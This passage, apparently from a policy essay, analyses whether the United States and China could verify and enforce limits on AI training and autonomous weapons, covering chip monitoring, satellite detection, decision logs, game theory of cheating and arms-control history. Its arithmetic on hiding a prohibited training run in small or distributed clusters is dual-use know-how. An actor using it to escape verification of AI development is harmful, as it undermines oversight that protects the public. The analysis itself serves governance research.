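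Devices that tap the network could help with that, because chips training a large model together exchange data constantly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Building taps that can keep up with a full-speed network is still an open problem, according to a blueprint for verifying frontier training that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites.

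Methods built into the chips vary most in how developed they are. Many chips already have features that protect them against hackers, and inspectors could adapt some of these. A more ambitious proposal would seal a second processor in with each AI chip to count the chip's operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no prototype of a scheme in which several governments would have to use cryptographic keys to approve a training run.

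Distrust is as big an obstacle as engineering. China would distrust a monitoring chip designed in California, and the United States would distrust one made by Huawei. Hatz cites a study that found a similar difficulty in American nuclear-safety cooperation with Russia and China. Sharing complex technology required engineers to work closely together, which risked exposing secrets.

Whistle-blower schemes need no new technology. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. Such schemes work best against big projects. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a secret site with 200 staff would have an 87% chance of exposure, compared with 18% for a site with 20 staff.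 These chances could be much lower in a country that imprisons people for talking to foreigners.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to do so very soon, but that the vast majority of methods require years of research first. Until then, states could use crude methods that are already available. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors increasingly use round-the-clock surveillance, and governments could put cameras and inspectors in data centres. If the inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, they could have them switched off, which is easy to confirm. The advanced methods would mainly let useful work continue while keeping its details private.

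### Sixteen chips and five years

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, and it would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but in real training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a realistic useful rate is about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. Sixteen of them manage 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> a second. At that rate, 10<sup>24</sup> operations take about 156 million seconds, or five years. (The two years in the earlier table assumed full speed.)

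The next table does the same calculation for larger clusters and adds Koopmanschap and Barten's findings about what a satellite might see.

| H100 chips | Power | Visible signs | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hotels and supermarkets | 1 month |
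| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Almost nothing | 5 years |

The middle rows are the problem, because a thousand chips could finish a prohibited run in a month in a building that looks like any other. Satellites couldn't detect that, so enforcing MIRI's limit would depend on tracking chips and on informants. A cap a hundred times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would be much easier to check. A thousand chips would need eight years to reach it, so anyone trying to break it sooner would have to build a facility large enough for satellites to see.

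Better algorithms shrink every number in the last column. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, someone with 16 chips could finish sooner by waiting 18 months, when the same capability would need only about a fifth as much compute. The run would then take just under a year, so the whole project would take about two and a half years instead of five. The run would also use well under 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the cap would have to keep falling to cover the same capability.

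Distributed training, in which clusters in different places work on one model, also weakens the limit. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each would have about a thousand chips in total. Even if slow connections wasted half the chips' time, they would finish 10<sup>24</sup> operations in two months. But the sites would have to exchange a lot of data, and dozens of sites would need more staff than one, so inspectors might detect the project through its network traffic or staffing even if they missed the buildings.

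A cap on training does little to control models as capable as those whose weights are already public, because people who have downloaded the weights can run or alter those models without a large training run.

### Autonomy leaves few traces

The same drone can run different software, so its wreckage may show that it could act without a human operator, but seldom shows whether it did. Inspecting the software would reveal more, but the owner could install a different version after the inspectors left, and a rival who saw the code for recognising targets would learn how to fool it.

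A weapon's behaviour in battle provides some evidence of whether it chooses its own targets. If a hundred drones keep finding new targets while jamming blocks every radio link and no cables connect them to pilots, the drones are choosing the targets themselves. A working link is much weaker evidence that a person is choosing, since the person at the other end may only be watching.

Armies could keep better evidence in decision logs. Each entry would record the software version, what the sensors detected, which target the system proposed, what the operator saw, and who approved the strike and when. Each entry would also contain a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone changed an old entry, it would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next. Once a day, the army could give the latest fingerprint to a neutral body. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about operations,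 but investigators could use it to detect whether the army had rewritten the log after a scandal. If they questioned a strike, the army could show them only the entries about it.

Such a log could prove that an authorised officer's key was used to approve a particular strike before the weapon fired. It could also expose careless approval, such as an officer approving 200 strikes in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. But it couldn't prove that the officer gave the decision any thought, that a program wasn't using the key, or that every drone kept a log. Investigators could look for strikes that matched no entry, but an army could deny that the drones were its own.

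Rivals have shared sensitive weapons data before. Scher and colleagues mention that under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. They also had to supply any equipment needed to read the data. But those data came from tests of a few kinds of missile, whereas combat logs would reveal tactics and sensor faults from thousands of attacks. States might therefore begin by sharing test logs and let only a trusted investigator see the combat logs.

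### Is verification fundamentally impossible?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because it takes place in software. Dasdan argues that people can copy weights instantly and train models in secret, and that nobody can test for dangerous capabilities without first building the system a treaty is meant to prevent.

Dasdan is right about copying, and none of the methods above solves that problem. The claim about secret training is true of small projects but too strong for the largest, which need hardware that is hard to hide. Ten thousand chips use as much power as a small town and come from a supply chain with very few companies in it. MIRI's draft limits compute instead of capability because of the testing problem, but a compute cap also stops harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones.

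Dasdan compares AI with nuclear weapons and treats civilian and military nuclear programmes as partly separable, which would make them easier to check than AI. Vaynman and Volpe consider these programmes hard to tell apart, and think inspections succeeded because they revealed little beyond what inspectors needed to check. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, limits on AI may be checkable even though civilian and military AI look alike. Much depends on whether inspectors can do their work without learning secrets. Methods such as repeating parts of a training run on jointly guarded computers are designed to make this possible.

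Dasdan also points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But most of those drones were flown remotely by people, and Dasdan describes the drones as physically observable. Their spread shows that armies at war will build weapons they need even when others can see them, which is a different problem from verification. Dasdan's stronger point is that checking autonomous drones would require access to targeting code, which no army wants to share. Logs only partly solve this problem.

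Later in the same paper, Dasdan accepts that specialised chips are easier to detect than software, but expects more efficient methods to erode that advantage. This is a better argument than the claim of impossibility, and the timing can be roughly estimated. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today will take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Such projects would start to escape satellite detection between those dates. Most of the confidential methods also need years of research, so they could be ready just as cheats stop needing the large data centres that the methods were designed to monitor.

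## Would rivals keep an agreement?

A government may cheat on an agreement even if it knows its rival will eventually find out, provided it gains enough first. Whether the United States and China would keep to limits on AI therefore depends largely on how long each could hide a violation and how the other could respond after discovering it.

### How long a cheat can hide

In the repeated game described near the start, a player who cheated gained 2 points in the first round and lost 2 in every later one. Suppose a round lasts a year and a government values each year's payoff at a fraction *d* of the previous year's. *d* is lower if the government is impatient or thinks the contest may end soon. As before, holding back is at least as good as cheating if *d* is at least 0.5.

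Secrecy makes this condition stricter. If the rival takes *k* years to notice, the cheat collects the extra 2 for *k* years before the losses begin. The gains are worth 2(1 − *d*<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − *d*) and the losses 2*d*<sup>*k*</sup>/(1 − *d*), so holding back is worthwhile only if *d*<sup>*k*</sup> is at least 0.5.

| Years before the rival notices | Lowest *d* at which restraint pays | Highest yearly chance of the contest ending |
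|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 7% |

The last column is for a perfectly patient government, which discounts the future only because the contest might end. If it saw a one-in-five chance of the contest ending each year, it would keep an agreement under which inspectors exposed cheating within three years, but it would cheat if it expected to go undetected for five years.

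These figures assume that the contest ends by chance, regardless of who has cheated. But a secret project that built superintelligence might end the contest in the cheat's favour, and then no threat of later punishment would work. When *d* is 0.9, permanent mutual restraint is worth 30 (3 a year) and permanent mutual racing is worth 10 (1 a year). If a secret project were certain to succeed, a side would gain by breaking the agreement for any prize above 30. If the project had only a one-in-five chance of succeeding before the rival discovered it and both sides went back to racing, the prize would have to exceed 110.

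### How large is the prize?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that enthusiasts expect AGI to give the country that has it military and cyber power that no other state can resist, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating rival political systems. The shield matters especially here, because fear of nuclear retaliation limits what the winner of an AI race could do to the loser. Better ways of finding submarines, like those Pruet and colleagues imagined, would weaken that fear too.

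James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI would not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. To disarm one, the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so even a superintelligence couldn't reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose some of its moves by tossing a coin in private. If the attacker's missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

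Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and no AGI but has nuclear weapons that make an invasion too dangerous for the United States. By the same reasoning, a China that had lost the AI race could still destroy American cities. If Fearon is right, a country that cheated successfully could still face retaliation later, and that threat would still deter cheating to some degree.

This reply depends on defenders having time to adapt. Fearon expects they will, because even a brilliant weapon design needs factories and trained troops before it changes a war. He concedes that an AI capable of highly effective mind control would defeat his countermeasures, though he thinks that unlikely. His argument is also mainly about conquering nuclear powers, and a government might break an agreement for a smaller gain. Fearon accepts, for example, that better targeting could help China seize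 Taiwan. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a president who expected it to bring supremacy might cheat even if Fearon were right.

Espionage reduces the prize for cheating on an agreement. Hatz cites a study by Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak at a similar rate, leaving rival teams close behind. In the repeated game, theft works much like detection, because a spy who steals a secret project's methods has also discovered the project. But the rival would then have the means to build the system the agreement was meant to prevent. Better security would stop dangerous models from spreading through theft, but it would also let a cheat keep its lead for longer.

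### Which past agreements lasted

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the present. They concluded that states have to want restraint and that it has to be feasible. States are more likely to want it when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. It is more feasible when the rules are clear, each side can see what the others are doing, and only a few countries need to agree. A weapon's military value matters most. Many of the successes involved weapons that armies didn't especially need, so they are weak evidence about a technology that might decide wars.

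Governments may abandon a ban on a weapon once they learn its value. In 1899, they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, and they renewed the ban in 1907. Less than a month into the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing cities. A promise not to use AI agents in cyberwar could fail in the same way once a government at war discovered how useful the agents were.

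The history of poison gas shows that an enemy's ability to retaliate matters. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres and argued that the 1899 declaration banned only gas delivered by projectiles. In the Second World War the major powers all had large stocks of gas, but they hardly used it in battle against enemies who could respond in kind. Japan did use small amounts against China, which had none. Treaties restricted gas in both wars, so a treaty alone can't explain the difference. By the second war, armies also knew that gas was unlikely to bring victory. This suggests that AI rivals are most likely to show restraint when they are well matched and have learnt that a capability isn't decisive, but with superintelligence they might learn this too late to hold back.

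The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 failed even though cheating was fairly easy to see. It limited the tonnage of large warships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75 for Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France. Japan had long resented its share and let the limits expire in 1936. Britain, France and the United States then agreed new limits among themselves, with an "escalator clause" that would raise them if Japan stayed out. A compute treaty that gave China a smaller allowance because it has fewer chips today would invite resentment like Japan's. An AI treaty could also include an escalator clause, so that members could respond to an outsider without abandoning every limit.

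The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. According to Scharre and Lamberth, it was building a second generation of biological weapons when it joined the treaty and continued in secret into the 1990s. If a cheat could expect to hide for 20 years, the formula above would require *d* to be at least 0.97. The Soviet case is the most worrying precedent for a promise not to do dangerous AI research, because a laboratory's work is hard to see and often has innocent uses. Even so, most countries have not used biological weapons, perhaps partly because an army that releases a disease may infect its own side.

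Governments gave up much less when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. The ban covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. It also defines the weapon by its purpose, so engineers can't get around the rule by changing a technical detail. A promise to keep AI from deciding on nuclear launches has similar advantages. The ban is weaker support for the Red Cross's proposal on autonomous weapons, because drones that hunt soldiers may have no equally useful substitute.

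States sometimes hold back without any agreement. The American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, but both countries cancelled their programmes in the 1980s. Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status made little difference to whether states kept it, and that the fear of others responding in kind mattered more. Two governments could therefore both avoid a dangerous use of AI even if they couldn't agree on how to inspect it, provided each would notice if the other began.

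Agreements can also end without cheating. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. In the winter of 2025–26, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them more worried about their own borders. They gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires. Six months is a long time in AI, so a country could prepare a great deal before its obligations ended. An AI treaty would need a notice period during which inspectors stayed in the data centres and the limits still applied.

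Countries outside an agreement can also undermine it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it worried about missiles from North Korea and Iran. Russia complained that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles didn't restrict China, and later broke it. An agreement between the United States and China would face the same problem if a third country came close to matching them in AI, though for now they have few serious competitors.

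### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that states can control a dual-use technology for decades. When it took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. According to Scharre and Lamberth, only nine do, and North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty. This is partly because of inspections and partly because bombs are hard to build. A parallel effort to limit the spread of missile technology has struggled as drones have rapidly become more common. Frontier training is closer to the nuclear case as long as it needs scarce chips, while models that anyone can download are closer to drones.

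The treaty is also better evidence about stopping others from catching up than about restraining the leaders, because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Hatz contrasts it with the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One study in Hatz's review argues that the later treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. It predicts that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like.

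The bombing of Hiroshima gave governments a shared understanding of the danger, and AI has had no comparable disaster. States also controlled early nuclear research, but companies do most frontier AI work, so a government would first have to make its own companies comply with an agreement.

Nuclear powers can also tolerate a little cheating, because a few hidden warheads hardly change the balance when each side has more than a thousand ready to use. If superintelligence brought a decisive advantage, one hidden project could matter more than everything the inspectors had checked. But if Fearon is right that it wouldn't, an AI agreement could survive small violations much as nuclear agreements have.

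### What Washington and Beijing have offered

Trump has been more willing to talk about limits than to accept inspection. In September he said he would "rather not integrate" American AI with China's, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News. In Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence might be "too super", but gave no details of their scope or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

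The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is also less firm than it sounds. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise was not in any written statement after the talks. If the two governments later disagree about which actions count as "major", they will have no agreed text to consult.

China's public position is more favourable to regulation, at least by the United Nations. In September Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman who warned against "malicious competition", also called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and said the UN should have the main role. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that China had just published a new version of its AI safety framework. But Guo did not offer to cap Chinese models or open the country's data centres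 to foreign inspectors.

Chinese leaders may also feel less urgency than American ones. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese leaders expect to catch up quickly even if the United States gets there first, as China did with electric cars and smartphones. A government that expects to catch up has less reason to cheat on an agreement, because it can survive being behind for a while, but it also has less reason to make concessions to get one.

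The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May that he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He also said the United States would put its own "best practices" and values into AI rules and then "roll those out to the world". He may be right about why China agreed to talk. But Chinese officials could easily see rules made this way as another Baruch Plan, and a country that signs because it is behind has a reason to leave when it catches up.

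Voters may put some pressure on the American government to keep an agreement. In the November midterms, voters from both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres, WGCU reports. Trump responded by urging communities to make the companies pay, while still promising to build more. The voters' opposition is weak evidence of support for a treaty, because many people object to data centres over noise and pollution and might be happy to see them built elsewhere. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. If many voters came to share her view, a president would find it harder to abandon an agreement. But Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out, so public opinion would probably put less pressure on Beijing.

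Actions that require some sacrifice would be better evidence of willingness than speeches. Each government could, for example, let the other's inspectors into one large data centre for a month. Acceptance would be hard to explain as publicity. A refusal wouldn't prove that either government intended to cheat, since both have secrets to protect.

### Punishing a violation

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep an agreement. Both have vetoes on the UN Security Council, so each would have to enforce the agreement against the other by itself or with its allies.

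The simplest response to cheating is to start racing again. The injured side needs nobody's permission to do this, and in the first payoff table it is also in that side's interest. The threat to race is less believable if racing is dangerous for everybody. In the earlier example where a second racer doubled the chance of losing control, joining the race was worse than staying out. A cheat might expect a government that believed this to do nothing.

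Permanent retaliation also means that one false alarm would end the agreement for good. If inspectors had a 10% chance each year of wrongly reporting a violation, the agreement would last ten years on average, even if neither side ever cheated. The accused country would need a chance to explain itself and admit more inspectors before its rival responded.

Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, proposes a range of responses, each with clear triggers. Access to advanced chips could depend on passing audits. If auditors confirmed a violation, suppliers could stop shipments or switch off chips remotely. Governments could add tariffs, financial restrictions and visa bans, and keep military action for extreme cases.

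Cutting off chips would work quickly against most countries because so few companies make them. The threat is weaker against China, which is building its own chip industry. Trump said on 20 November that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". The same day, Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy and was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right about the gap, chip controls could still hurt China for some time. But the threat works only while China can still buy chips from the United States, and Washington is already tightening the controls even though there is no agreement for China to break.

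Hackers who gained control of remote switches in chips could shut down hospitals and banks that relied on them, and a government could threaten to use the switches in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. China would have good reason to refuse chips that the US government could turn off.

Trade sanctions don't depend on China's need for foreign chips, but they hurt the country that imposes them. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted its exports of rare earths, and a year later the two governments were still negotiating over the supply. Sanctions also usually take time to work, so they could be useful against a violation that would take years to produce results, but much less useful against a project months from success.

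Brundage distinguishes military enforcement from the preventive strikes many people fear, because enforcement would follow the violation of a clearly defined standard. A clear rule would help governments tell a punishment from the start of a wider war. However, Fearon's argument about conquest also implies limits on enforcement between nuclear powers. The United States has failed to make even North Korea give up its nuclear programme, and China could retaliate far more heavily. Threats of force are more believable against a small country or private group, but powerful members could also use them to stop weaker countries from developing AI that the agreement allows.

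Rewards for keeping an agreement carry less risk of war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members use nuclear power for peaceful purposes, and Brundage suggests offering countries early access to some of AI's commercial benefits. In the payoff table, raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4 would lower the required *d* from 0.5 to 0.25. If cheating stayed hidden for three years, the required *d* would fall from 0.79 to 0.63. But many of the most valuable benefits would come from dual-use systems, such as an AI model that could design better batteries for both a partner's cars and its drones.
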